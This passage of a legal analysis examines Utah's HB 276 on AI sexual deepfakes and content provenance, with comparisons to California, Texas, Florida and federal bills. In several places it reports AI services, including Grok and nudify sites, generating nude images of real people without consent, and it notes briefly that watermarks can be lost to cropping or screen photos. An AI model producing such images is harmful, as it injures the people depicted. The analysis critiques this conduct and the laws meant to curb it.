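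One day is too short a time to judge the ban, and some of those sites may still close or block European visitors. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. Working through these companies may be more effective than pursuing each operator, because apps depend on stores and advertising to find customers. HB 276 puts no comparable duty on app stores. Utah relies on victims to take action against nudify sites, and a victim must know which site made the picture and find someone to sue.

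## How a victim can sue, and what stands in the way

If the nurse's fake nude is still on the forum after 9:00 on Wednesday, 6 January 2027, the forum has violated section 301 of the Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act, because it received a valid report and did not comply. The FTC can pursue the forum under federal law, but the state won't enforce the Utah rule for her, so she has to sue.

HB 276 adds only chapter 72c, the provenance act, to the list of laws that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. The Legislature's own summary could mislead a victim about this, because the bill's long title includes the phrase "enforcement by the Division of Consumer Protection" without specifying which half of the law it means. The division may also publish a list of businesses that violate the laws it enforces, but it won't list a forum for ignoring reports of fake nudes.

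### Who can sue, and for what

Section 303 gives the right to sue to "a person" injured by the violation, or to the heirs of a person who has died. It doesn't expressly require the plaintiff to be the person in the picture, so the nurse's husband could argue that the forum injured him too, though a court may well limit the claim to the person shown without consent. The plaintiff also doesn't have to live in Utah. The provenance act defines a "user" as a Utah resident, but the chapter on intimate fakes has no such limit.

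If the nurse wins, the court must order the forum to stop the violation and to remove or destroy the picture and every copy it possesses or controls. The order won't affect copies that visitors have saved. She also recovers her attorney fees and her actual damages, which could include therapy bills, pay for lost shifts and compensation for distress. A jury can rely on testimony from her and the people around her as evidence of her distress.

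It may be harder to show how much of the harm the forum caused. If 4,000 people saw the picture before the deadline and 200 saw it afterward, the forum will argue that it owes her only for the harm from the last 200 views, because it broke no Utah rule until Wednesday morning. She can answer that the worst part was reporting the picture and then watching it stay up. But if the forum removed it an hour late, her damages could be close to nothing. Under the January bill, she could have collected a guaranteed sum without having this argument.

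A victim can seek punitive damages if the violation was willful, reckless or malicious. A forum could face them if its staff read her report and laughed at it, but probably not if its only moderator was in the hospital. Utah's general statute on punitive damages normally requires an award of compensatory damages first. It lets other statutes make exceptions, but it is unclear whether HB 276 does.

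A plaintiff who can't prove any loss, such as a man who reported a fake of himself out of principle but wasn't distressed by it, can still sue. Section 303 offers him "actual damages sustained, if any", so he would probably receive no money himself, but the court would order the forum to destroy the picture and pay his lawyer.

Each failure to comply after a notice is a separate violation. If the nurse reports the original post and two reposts, and the forum ignores all three reports, it commits three violations. Giles listed a similar rule, on separate distributions, among the law's benefits for victims. Most of that benefit disappeared when statutory damages were dropped, because they would have multiplied with the number of violations. Actual damages don't multiply this way, since a court won't compensate the same distress three times.

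A victim can sue until ten years after the violation or three years after discovering it, whichever is later. The nurse has until 6 January 2037, ten years after the violation. The three-year limit matters only if a victim learns of the violation more than seven years after it happened. For example, if an AI service delivers a fake in June 2027 and the woman in it finds out in June 2036, she can sue until June 2039.

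### The platform's safe harbor

Under section 304, the forum is not liable if it shows that it maintained removal procedures that comply with the law and that it responded to notices in good faith. In judging good faith, the court must consider the forum's size and resources, the volume of content on it, the effectiveness of its proactive measures, and industry standards.

Suppose the forum has a good reporting form and a clean record, but its moderator misread the nurse's link and deleted the wrong picture. The forum would say that it had proper procedures and made an honest mistake, which is all section 304 requires. The nurse would point to the next subsection, which protects a platform if it had no actual knowledge of the fake before the notice and then complied with the takedown requirements. The forum didn't comply, because it left the fake up.

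Her reading makes the safe harbor nearly redundant, because a platform that complied has not violated section 301. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a provision with no effect. She can answer that the safe harbor would still let an innocent platform end the case early and recover its fees. The forum's reading looks slightly stronger. If courts adopt it, the 48-hour deadline will be much less strict than it appears, because a platform with a working system could miss it by an honest mistake and owe the victim nothing.

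### Facts she needs before she can see the evidence

In most lawsuits, the plaintiff describes what happened and the defendant raises any defenses. Under HB 276, the forum still has to prove the safe harbor, but the nurse's complaint must already contain specific facts showing that the safe harbor doesn't apply. Because the forum can challenge the complaint before answering it, she may need those facts before discovery, the stage when each side has to hand over evidence.

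A victim can't know what happened inside the company, but under section 305 she can plead facts showing any one of several failures, and one of these options suits a plaintiff who sent a report. She has to give the date and method of her notice, its contents, the forum's response or lack of one, and facts showing that the forum didn't comply. If she kept a copy of the form, any confirmation, and a dated screenshot of the page after the deadline, she can do this from her own records, and the heightened pleading standard is less severe than it sounds. It is much harder to meet for a victim who used a web form that sends no confirmation and who saved nothing.

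A victim suing an AI service has similar options. She can allege that the service distributed a fake of her without requesting or obtaining her consent, and she knows whether anyone asked. But she first has to find out which service made the picture, and the person who posted it may be the only one who knows.

Anyone can check whether a nudify site advertises that it undresses people, or whether it has published a policy. Tests by journalists, like those of Grok in January 2026, can show how a service handles requests. But a victim whose case depends on what a company's employees knew may have to sue the poster first and subpoena the company's records in that lawsuit, which is slow and expensive.

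If the victim's second complaint is too general, the case ends permanently. The table shows who pays the lawyers' fees, assuming the usual American rule that each side pays its own unless a statute provides otherwise.

| How the case ends | Suit against a platform | Suit against an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff wins | The platform pays her fees | The service pays her fees |
| The court dismisses her first complaint as too general | Each side pays its own | Each side pays its own |
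| The court dismisses her amended complaint for the same reason | She pays for the platform's second motion | She pays for the service's second motion |
| The company establishes its safe harbor by motion before trial | She pays the platform's fees | Each side pays its own |
| The company wins at trial | Each side pays its own | Each side pays its own |

The fourth row should worry the nurse most. On a motion to dismiss, a court normally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the forum will rarely be able to prove its good faith that early. It is more likely to succeed on a motion for summary judgment, which usually comes after discovery, when its legal bill is far larger. If its lawyers have charged $60,000 by then, she could owe whatever part of that the court considers reasonable, even though she reported the picture correctly and it stayed up for a week.

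Oddly, only platforms get this protection. AI services can also establish their safe harbors before trial, but HB 276 doesn't award them fees for doing so. Suing a nudify site is therefore less financially risky than suing a forum, provided that the victim can find the operator.

### If a moderator saw the picture first

Now suppose the nurse never sent a report. A moderator opened the picture on Monday, realized from the comments that it was a fake made without her consent, and left it up. A friend tells her about it in February, after the man who posted it has taken it down.

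Section 305 seems to cover a victim who sent the platform no notice. She must plead that the platform had actual knowledge of the fake and failed to take reasonable steps to remove it within 48 hours. But she would be suing under section 301, which describes only one way for a platform to "knowingly allow" a fake, namely receiving a notice and then failing to comply.

A victim could argue that section 301 gives one example of knowingly allowing a fake, since it says "if" and not "only if". A moderator who sees a fake and leaves it up is knowingly allowing it in the ordinary sense of the words. The safe harbor also supports her argument. One of its conditions is that the platform had no actual knowledge of the image before receiving notice, which would be strange if earlier knowledge never mattered. Legislators added the pleading rule in February, so it isn't a leftover from the January bill.

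The forum would reply that section 301 reads like a definition, and that section 303 counts violations only by failures "after receiving notice". It could add that the February rewrite dropped the January rule on platforms that already knew of a fake. The forum would probably win, but she has a reasonable argument. A victim who finds the picture while it is still online can avoid this dispute by reporting it.

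### Does the pleading rule apply in federal court?

In *Berk v. Choy*, decided on 20 January 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that federal courts must not apply a Delaware law requiring malpractice plaintiffs to provide a medical professional's affidavit that the suit has merit. The law conflicts with a valid federal rule of procedure, according to SCOTUSblog's *Berk v. Choy* (2026). That rule, Rule 8, requires a short and plain statement of the claim.

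HB 276 requires detail in the complaint itself, not a separate affidavit, so a company could argue that *Berk v. Choy* doesn't apply. McCarter & English's *Berk v. Choy and the Evolving Gatekeeper Function of Federal Courts* lends some support to that argument by describing the decision as one about state laws that demand evidence at the filing stage. But the Court reasoned more broadly. In a passage quoted by Benesch, another law firm, it inferred that Rule 8 rules out "requiring even more information on the same topic", whether in the pleading or on an attached sheet.

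JD Supra's *Federal Pleading Standard Prevails* explains that the test is whether a valid federal rule answers the question in dispute. Here the question is how much detail a complaint must contain. Rule 8 answers it for most claims, and Rule 9 requires more detail for particular matters such as fraud. Utah's pleading rule for suits against platforms therefore probably doesn't apply in federal court. Its rule for suits against AI services seems even less likely to apply, because requiring "dates, communications, and other evidence" conflicts with *Berk* even on the narrow description.

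If the pleading rule does not apply in federal court, the penalty for a second inadequate complaint presumably would not either. The fee award for a platform that establishes its safe harbor is more likely to apply, since federal courts generally follow state law on attorney fees when the claim comes from state law.

Cleary Gottlieb's *United States Supreme Court* advises litigants to consider such differences when they choose a court, but the nurse may not have a choice. A claim based only on state law normally gets into federal court if the parties are from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, so she couldn't sue a Utah company there. The loss of statutory damages also makes $75,000 harder to reach. A company from another state can often move a large case to federal court, but it would probably give up the pleading rule by doing so.

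Legislators added that rule about three weeks after the Court decided *Berk*. They could have limited the damage by relying more on the safe harbor for protection and less on requirements for the complaint.

### Other ways to sue

HB 276 does not give the nurse a right to sue the man who posted the picture, and the laws that target people like him apply inconsistently to fakes.

In the same session, the Utah Legislature (2026) adopted SB 310, a uniform act on intimate images that takes effect on 6 May 2026. It lets a victim sue anyone who intentionally discloses, or threatens to disclose, a private intimate image while knowing that the identifiable person in it did not consent. A winning plaintiff may recover her proven damages or statutory damages of up to $10,000 from each defendant, whichever is greater, as well as whatever the defendant earned from the image and punitive damages. The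 court can also award attorney fees and keep her name out of the public filings, a protection that HB 276 doesn't expressly provide. She has four years to sue from when she discovered the disclosure or should have discovered it.

The nurse probably can't sue under SB 310, which doesn't mention fakes. The image has to show the uncovered body parts "of a depicted individual", and in a fake nude only the face is hers. The image also has to be private, which is hard to argue when it combines an invented body with a photograph from a public profile. If the man had leaked a real nude, she could have sought up to $10,000 from him without proving any loss. For the fake, her better state claim against him is for abuse of identity under SB 256, unless he labeled the picture as a simulation.

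The federal claim, added to the U.S. Code in 2022, lets a plaintiff recover either actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. The fixed sum greatly helps a plaintiff who cannot prove a loss. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama described a case over a private video disclosed on Facebook in which the plaintiff disclaimed any actual damages and sought the full $150,000. Under HB 276, the same choice would get her only an injunction and her lawyer's fees. However, it is unsettled whether the federal claim covers fakes.

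The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025) would settle that by letting a person depicted in a realistic sexual fake sue anyone who knowingly disclosed it, solicited and received it, or made or possessed it with intent to disclose it. The defendant must have known or recklessly disregarded that the person didn't consent. Making a fake would be enough even without a plan to share it, if the maker also knew or recklessly disregarded that it was likely to harm the person depicted. This would cover a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop, which Utah's criminal law on distribution doesn't cover.

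| Law | Whom it reaches | Covers fakes? | Payment without proof of loss | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 276 | Platforms that fail to act on reports, and AI services | Covers only fakes | None beyond attorney fees | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 310 | Anyone who intentionally discloses or threatens to disclose an image | Probably not | Up to $10,000 per defendant | Start date of 6 May 2026 |
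| Federal claim of 2022 | Anyone who discloses an image knowing of, or recklessly disregarding, the lack of consent | Unsettled | $150,000 | In force |
| DEFIANCE Act | Also people who make, solicit or hold fakes | Yes | $150,000, or $250,000 if linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment | Passed the Senate only |

Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* (2026) describes the DEFIANCE Act as creating liability for individuals and not for the platforms where people share fakes. That is likely true in practice for an ordinary forum, which Section 230 would generally protect. But the bill applies to "any person", which normally includes companies, so a victim could try to sue a nudify service under it. The operator would answer that its software made the picture automatically and that nobody there knew about it. HB 276 avoids that argument because its ban on AI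 services doesn't depend on what the operator knew.

The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, but the House hasn't voted on it. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Semblen's congressional tracker, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), lists the bill as held at the House desk. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't act before its December break.

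## Rules on recording where an image came from

The Digital Content Provenance Standards Act, the other half of HB 276, applies to ordinary photos as well as sexually explicit deepfakes, and it doesn't require companies to take images down. Utah's legislators took much of the wording from California, which rewrote its version six months after Utah's governor signed HB 276.

### How a file can carry its own history

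The best-known system comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards group that Google, Meta and Microsoft help steer. When an AI tool that uses this system makes a picture, it also writes a short record, called a manifest, with the tool's name, the time and a statement that AI made the picture. The tool adds an exact hash of the picture to the record and signs the record with a secret key that only the company behind the tool holds. A certificate, similar to the ones that secure websites use, links the key to the company.

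Anyone with the right software can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If someone has repainted the sky, the new hash won't match the one in the record. If someone has edited the record to claim that a camera took the picture, the signature check will fail.

An image that passes both checks can still be fake. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specifications claim only that software can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain bits of the file. Other bits, in an "exclusion range", are not protected. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that viewers still have to decide how far they trust the signer. If someone photographs a fake nude on a computer screen, the camera can sign the result with an accurate record that a camera took it.

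Removing a record of an image's origin is much easier than forging one. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the record out, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so viewers can't infer anything about an image's origin from a missing record. The image may have come from an old camera, an AI tool that adds no record, or a website that removed it.

To add a watermark, the AI tool changes the pixels themselves, by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a detector can recognize. The pattern can survive when someone deletes the record attached to the file. But it usually carries much less information than a manifest, and people often need the company's own detector to find it. HB 276 allows either method, because its definition of provenance data covers both data embedded in the content and data attached to it. The law's term for a marking that is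 present but not easily noticed is a "latent disclosure".

### What platforms must do

Large social media platforms, search engines and mass messaging services must detect provenance data, tell users when it is available and let them inspect it, and must not knowingly strip it. A messaging service counts as "mass" if users can send something to more than 100 people at once.

HB 276 doesn't require a visible "AI-generated" label. A small icon that opens a page of technical details about the image's origin would probably be enough. The platform can also link to another website that displays this data, or let users download it. An earlier draft would have let platforms offer a download of the image with the data attached, but a House amendment, which appears in the Utah State Senate committee's report, limited the download to the data. This avoids encouraging platforms to offer downloads of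 fake nude images.

The threshold is 2 million monthly users, and the Utah Legislature defined a "user" in this chapter as a Utah resident. Utah has about 3.5 million people, so on a literal reading, a platform is covered only if more than half of the state uses it in a month. YouTube and Facebook might qualify, but X, where Grok posted its pictures in January 2026, probably would not.

The Division of Consumer Protection could answer that legislators meant to copy California's threshold, which has the same number but no such definition. Legislators may have added the definition only so that platforms would owe these duties to people in Utah. That is plausible, but the definition expressly includes people who use a "platform", so a company just under the threshold would have the better argument.

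### What AI companies and camera makers must do

AI developers with more than 1 million monthly "visitors or users" must put the latent disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The law doesn't define "visitors", so people outside Utah probably count, and this threshold is much easier to reach than the one for platforms.

The disclosure must give the time and date, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable. It must also contain either a digital signature that can prove whether AI made or altered the content, or "the name of the capture device manufacturer". The second option makes no sense for an AI company and is almost certainly left over from the section on cameras, which contains the same words. In the text printed by CalMatters (2026), the parallel line in California's law requires "the name of the covered provider".

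The mistake could matter when someone edits a photograph. Suppose a user uploads a picture taken on a Samsung phone, and an AI service removes the clothes from the woman in it. Read literally, the law would let the service mark the result with the date and the word "Samsung" without mentioning AI. A court would have good reason to reject that reading, since the disclosure must also be consistent with industry standards. The Legislature could fix the mistake by changing three words.

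The requirements for camera makers are fairly light. From 2028, new devices must record the time and date, along with either the manufacturer's name or a signature. Phones already write the maker's name and the time into ordinary photo metadata, so many may comply without changes. That metadata is unsigned, and anyone can edit it. Manufacturers may also let users turn the disclosure off.

The standards for state agencies will cover only web pages where people obtain a service or complete a transaction. An instructional video on a license renewal page might qualify. Each item would need a record of the tool that made it, the date, an identifier and the identifiers of any earlier versions. Material from before 2027 is exempt.

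### Fines and who imposes them

The director of the Division of Consumer Protection can impose the law's fines without going to court. The division can also sue, and a judge can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation, order it to stop and make it give up money it earned by breaking the law. A company that disobeys an administrative or court order risks a fine of up to $5,000 for each breach. If the division wins in court, the company must pay the division's legal and investigative costs.

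HB 276 doesn't specify what counts as one violation. A platform that strips the provenance data from 10,000 videos could owe up to $25 million if each video counts separately, or up to $2,500 if the division treats the whole practice as one violation. The higher figure would worry even a large company, but the lower one is less than the legal fees for handling the complaint.

Unlike a victim suing under the other half of the law, the division doesn't have to meet a heightened pleading standard or overcome a safe harbor. But victims can't sue under the provenance rules, so the nurse could only complain to the division and hope that it acts.

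### The California law that Utah copied

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), also known as AB 853, postponed it to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms, camera makers and websites that offer AI models for download. Utah's ban on stripping provenance data repeats AB 853 almost word for word.

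California's governor signed two more bills on 30 September 2026. SB 1000 took effect immediately. It removed the threshold of 1 million users for AI developers, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. AB 2713 contains the new platform rules, which start on the same day as Utah's (GovBuddy, *AB 2713*, 2026).

| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers covered | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users, from 1 January 2027 | Any size, since 30 September 2026 |
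| What the AI marking must convey | Time and date, and a signature showing AI use (or, by mistake, a camera maker's name) | Developer, system and version, time and date, a unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content |
| How hard the marking must be to remove | As industry standards provide | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where feasible |
| Free public tool for checking content | Not required | Required |
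| What platforms must show from 1 January 2027 | That data is available, and a way to inspect it | Also whether the data identifies the content as AI-made or camera-made, and the name of the system or device |
| File-sharing platforms | Not covered | Covered if large |
| Websites offering AI models for download | Not covered | From 1 January 2027, may not knowingly offer models that add no marking |
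| Cameras and phones | Any device produced for sale in the state from 2028 | Devices *first* produced for sale in the state from 2028 |
| Penalty | Up to $2,500 per violation | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |

Utah's version is weaker than California's in nearly every respect, but a one-word difference arguably makes its camera rule broader. If a manufacturer launches a phone in 2026 and still produces it in 2028, Utah's rule covers the later units, while California's arguably covers only models that are new in 2028. The exception for technical feasibility should prevent this difference from causing much trouble.

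California's law doesn't let private citizens sue either, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes. But city attorneys and county counsel can bring cases as well as the state attorney general, so more officials can sue a company there.

### Will every state write its own standard?

Utah's law refers to "widely adopted specifications", as California's does, instead of inventing its own technical standard. A company that meets California's more detailed rules will already have met nearly all of Utah's, and nothing in one state's rules seems to forbid what the other requires. Technology companies' frequent objection that separate state laws will force them to build a different system for each state is therefore fairly weak here.

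Europe seems to be moving the same way. Duane Morris' *From Disclosure to Detection* (2026) describes the European and Californian rules that took effect on 2 August as differing in scope but converging on a single theme. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), whose title gives the date a day early, the chairs of the European working group on marking AI content call their rules "aligned" with California's. A California senator published the quotation, so it is unsurprisingly favourable to the state's law, but the chairs were also describing rules they had helped to write.

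The objection is stronger as a prediction. Utah copied a text that California then changed, and the two laws will diverge further unless Utah's legislators follow California's changes. A small developer now has no duties in Utah but a full set in California, and working out what to do costs money, even if the practical answer is to follow the stricter state.

The companies cause much of the present fragmentation. IPTC (2026), the standards body for news media, compared the markings that AI tools add with the ones that platforms read. Google and OpenAI both use C2PA records, but in different versions. Meta's AI tool uses a tag that IPTC developed for photo metadata. Instagram seems to look for that tag and ignore C2PA, while LinkedIn does the opposite. Pinterest looks for both but misses Google's version of C2PA.

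Utah's law could reduce this confusion. If both systems count as widely adopted specifications, as seems likely, a covered platform will have to detect both. (IPTC would like that result, since it promotes one of them.)

### Do platforms keep and show the data?

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes the test closest to Utah's rule on stripping provenance records. Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a C2PA record and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. Indicator audited labels instead, in October 2025 and March 2026. In August, it and the human rights group WITNESS checked whether AI companies offered the detection tools that California had just begun to require.

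| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | All eight removed the record; only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 correctly labeled, or 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105, or 14% |
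| Indicator and WITNESS, August 2026 | 13 AI companies, 243 tests | Seven had no dedicated public detector; of the other six, one identified all of its company's images |

The *Post* tested only one video, but platforms process uploads automatically, so a site that strips the record from one Sora video with default settings probably strips it from others like it. The test is more than a year old, though, and some of the eight platforms may have changed their systems since.

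The labeling audits count a missing label as a failure whether the platform missed the record or the AI tool never added one. In March, Indicator used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognized everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, which would explain a score of about two-thirds. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled every item from OpenAI's models. Labeling therefore works well when the tool and the platform use the same system, and mandatory detection would probably raise the scores.

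Every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits. None of these laws had taken effect by then, but the companies knew they were coming.

From January, a covered platform that treats uploads as all eight did in the *Post*'s test will have trouble defending itself in Utah. It might argue that it didn't "knowingly" strip anything because its software compresses every video and the record is lost in the process, but that's hard to believe after a national newspaper has published the result. A better argument is that compression changes the file, so the old hash no longer matches and the old record, if kept unchanged, would fail its own check. But C2PA records can list edits, so the platform could sign a new record that includes the compression and the earlier history. The remaining question would be whether this is feasible for millions of uploads a day.

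X is testing automatic detection and labeling of posts that may be AI-generated, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). The labels could help viewers, but they wouldn't satisfy Utah's rule if it applied to X, because a label based on X's own guess doesn't let anyone inspect the original record.

The record can also disappear before a video reaches any platform. In early 2026, a reporter for The Decoder saved a Sora video by right-clicking it, and the copy had no record, although another copy of a Sora video did have one.

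### Do watermarks survive editing?

Watermarks are meant to survive the steps that destroy a record, but they don't always. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, reviewed the main detectors over the summer (EBU, 2026). Google's SynthID watermark can become hard to detect after heavy compression, filters or edits, and its detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. In July, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the watermark should survive common edits but that heavy cropping may remove it.

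These examples show that a determined person can remove a watermark without special skill, but not how often an ordinary repost would lose one. Programs that claim to strip SynthID are also available online.

Each detector checks for its own company's watermark, so someone with a suspicious picture may have to try several. This is slowly improving. OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026, and its detector also checks for C2PA records. HB 276 doesn't require developers to offer a detector, so people in Utah will depend on the ones companies build for California and Europe.

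### What this does for the person in the picture

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) lists nonconsensual deepfake pornography among the harms that are reasons for provenance rules. But the nurse already knows that the picture of her is fake. A label may help her convince her employer, but it won't make her colleagues forget the picture. The forum in her case is also probably far too small for the rules to apply.

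The data could be more useful to her as evidence. Before she can sue the AI service that made the picture, she has to identify it, and a valid signature would let her do that. If a platform claims that the picture is a real photograph, and therefore outside HB 276's takedown rules, a signed record from an AI tool is good evidence against that claim. The time of creation might also help her work out who could have made the picture.

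For any of this she needs the original file. A screenshot won't contain the record, and once the platform removes the post, the file may be out of her reach. She would do well to save the file itself before reporting it. (If the person shown is a minor, saving a copy could itself be a crime, so the family should ask the police first.)

This evidence is easily lost. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), researchers generated an image and a video with Grok and found C2PA data in both, but no SynthID watermark or visible mark. If a platform strips the C2PA data when someone posts a Grok fake, the researchers' checks would find nothing in the copy others see.

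Even an intact record won't identify the man who made the fake. Utah requires platforms to preserve and show only "system" provenance data, which by definition can't reasonably be linked to a particular user. This protects people who may not want every photograph to identify them, but it also protects him. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes hiding information about the user in each AI image so that investigators could trace it after abuse. That would help the nurse a great deal, but it would also make many harmless pictures traceable. Without that hidden information, she can use the record to identify the service and then try to get the user's details through a lawsuit.

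Labels may also help someone who posts an unlabeled fake defend against an identity claim under SB 256, because a clear notice that the content is a simulation defeats that claim. The poster might argue that the platform's automatic "AI-generated" label provided the notice. The person depicted could reply that the provenance act expressly leaves other remedies in place, and that the poster shouldn't benefit from a label he never added. That reply seems stronger, but SB 256 would protect the people depicted more reliably if it required the poster to give the notice.

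Her biggest problem is that the man may choose a tool that adds no data. A nudify site with fewer than 1 million monthly visitors does not have to add it, and a larger one that already ignores the consent law is unlikely to follow the metadata rules either. Someone who runs an open-source model on his own computer can turn the marking off. Utah's law lacks two rules that might have helped a little: California's ban on download sites that knowingly offer unmarked models, and the license-revocation rule that Utah's legislators dropped in February.

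Unmarked fakes could become more convincing as marking spreads. If viewers get used to seeing labels on AI pictures, some will assume that a picture without one is real. From 2028, someone could also display a fake on a screen and photograph it with a new phone. The photograph would lack the AI tool's record, and perhaps the watermark, but would carry a genuine marking from the phone's manufacturer.

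## How other states regulate sexual deepfakes

By 30 July 2026, 48 states had laws on pornographic deepfakes, up from 45 a year earlier, according to *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026), a newsletter from the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia. The count includes any state with a law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material or on pornographic deepfakes of adults, and 36 states have both. Ryan does not give separate totals for the two kinds of law.

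On 20 October 2025, Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a consumer advocacy group's list of bills, showed enacted laws protecting everyone in 44 states and laws protecting only minors in Mississippi and West Virginia. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* gave the same total of 46 states for January 2026, so at least 44 states probably protect adults now. The number of states with both kinds of law is less reliable. Ballotpedia put it at 18 in January, and some of the jump to 36 may come from a change in how it sorts the laws.

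The totals also don't show how widely states differ in what they prohibit. As of January 2026, only 28 states had banned creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to MultiState figures cited in *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026). Arizona's HB 2678 covers explicit AI images of an actual minor, while Texas's SB 20 also covers images of invented children, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*.

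Most state laws on sexual deepfakes target individuals. Public Citizen lists nearly 100 enacted laws and marks only two, California's AB 621 and Florida's HB 1161, as platform requirements. It doesn't mark Texas's SB 441 that way, although that law regulates websites, nudify apps and payment companies as well as individuals. These three laws, all from 2025, are the most useful comparisons with HB 276.

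### The person who makes or shares a fake

Utah punishes only distribution, but Texas also makes it a crime to create a realistic sexual fake of an adult, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. Texas's *S.B. No. 441*, in effect since 1 September 2025, applies to anyone who knowingly produces such a fake, or distributes it electronically, without valid consent. Consent is valid only if the person depicted signed a plain-language agreement describing the fake.

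In Texas, a first offense is a class A misdemeanor. It becomes a third-degree felony if the offender has a previous conviction under the section or the person depicted is under 18. Threatening to make or distribute a fake to coerce or harass someone is a lesser misdemeanor. Labeling the image as fake is not a defense in Texas, whereas a clear notice can defeat an identity claim under Utah's SB 256.

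In Texas, the right to sue the maker is narrower than the crime. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant intended to harm her, that the fake did harm her, and that it or something accompanying it revealed her identity. If a colleague makes a fake nude of her for his own use, he commits a crime, but she probably can't sue him, because he didn't intend to harm her. A plaintiff can use a pseudonym, and she has ten years to sue from when she discovers the picture or turns 18, whichever is later.

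The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026) lists three ways to commit a misdemeanor with a "sexually expressive image" in North Dakota: creating or possessing one made surreptitiously and without consent, distributing one in order to harm or humiliate the person in it, and distributing one after that person has given notice not to. The third rule is unusual, and it does not require prosecutors to prove why the image was distributed. Victims can also sue and recover statutory damages instead of proving their losses.

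### Takedown deadlines in Florida and Texas

Florida's *Brooke's Law* (HB 1161, 2025) became law three weeks after the federal Take It Down Act and copies much of it. It covers the same kinds of platform, requires the same four items in a report, and sets the same 48-hour limit for removal. Like HB 276, it applies only to fakes. Platforms had to have a reporting process by 31 December 2025, nearly five months before the federal deadline.

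In Florida, a failure to "reasonably comply" with the takedown rules is an unfair or deceptive practice. The Florida Senate names the state's Department of Legal Affairs and local state attorneys as enforcers. Because of the word "reasonably", which is also in the federal act, a platform that is an hour late has a better defense in Florida than in Utah. Florida also copied the federal protection for platforms that remove lawful pictures in good faith.

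Texas gives websites 72 hours to remove a reported sexual deepfake, compared with 48 hours in Utah. The longer deadline now makes little practical difference to most platforms, because they also have to meet the shorter federal one.

Texas is stricter in other respects. SB 441 applies to anyone who owns a website or app, so read literally, it covers a newspaper with a comment section, which HB 276 leaves out. SB 441 doesn't require the request to include a signature or a statement of good faith. If the owner misses the deadline, the person depicted can sue for damages, and the owner has no safe harbor for honest mistakes. The Texas attorney general can also seek an injunction against repeat offenders and recover the state's legal costs.

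Texas victims could already sue over ignored reports 16 months before HB 276 takes effect. Utah's version is new mainly in how much it protects defendants.

### California's rules for nudify services

The California Legislature's AB 621, *Deepfake pornography* (2025), lets people sue those who create and share sexual deepfakes of them. The defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, that the person depicted did not consent. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Section 1708.86 of the California Civil Code*.

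The operator of a nudify site could say that he had no way of knowing whether the woman in an uploaded photograph agreed. AB 621 presumes that he knew she didn't, unless he produces her express written consent. It is no defense that the site told its users not to undress people without permission. The law also treats the operator as having disclosed the picture, which avoids an argument over whether sending a file to one customer counts. (Utah reaches the same result through its broad definition of "distribute".)

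This presumption covers only a "deepfake pornography service", meaning a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create sexual fakes. A general chatbot such as Grok almost certainly doesn't qualify. Unlike Utah under HB 276, California would therefore have to prove that xAI knew or should have known about the lack of consent, or that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided someone else's violation.

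California's attorney general nevertheless relied partly on the two-week-old deepfake pornography law in a cease-and-desist letter to xAI on 16 January (CalMatters, 2026). The attorney general used AB 621's term in demanding that xAI stop creating "digitized sexually explicit material" without consent, as quoted in Engadget's *California AG sends cease and desist to xAI over Grok's explicit deepfakes*. Only a court ruling could settle whether the law applies to a general chatbot.

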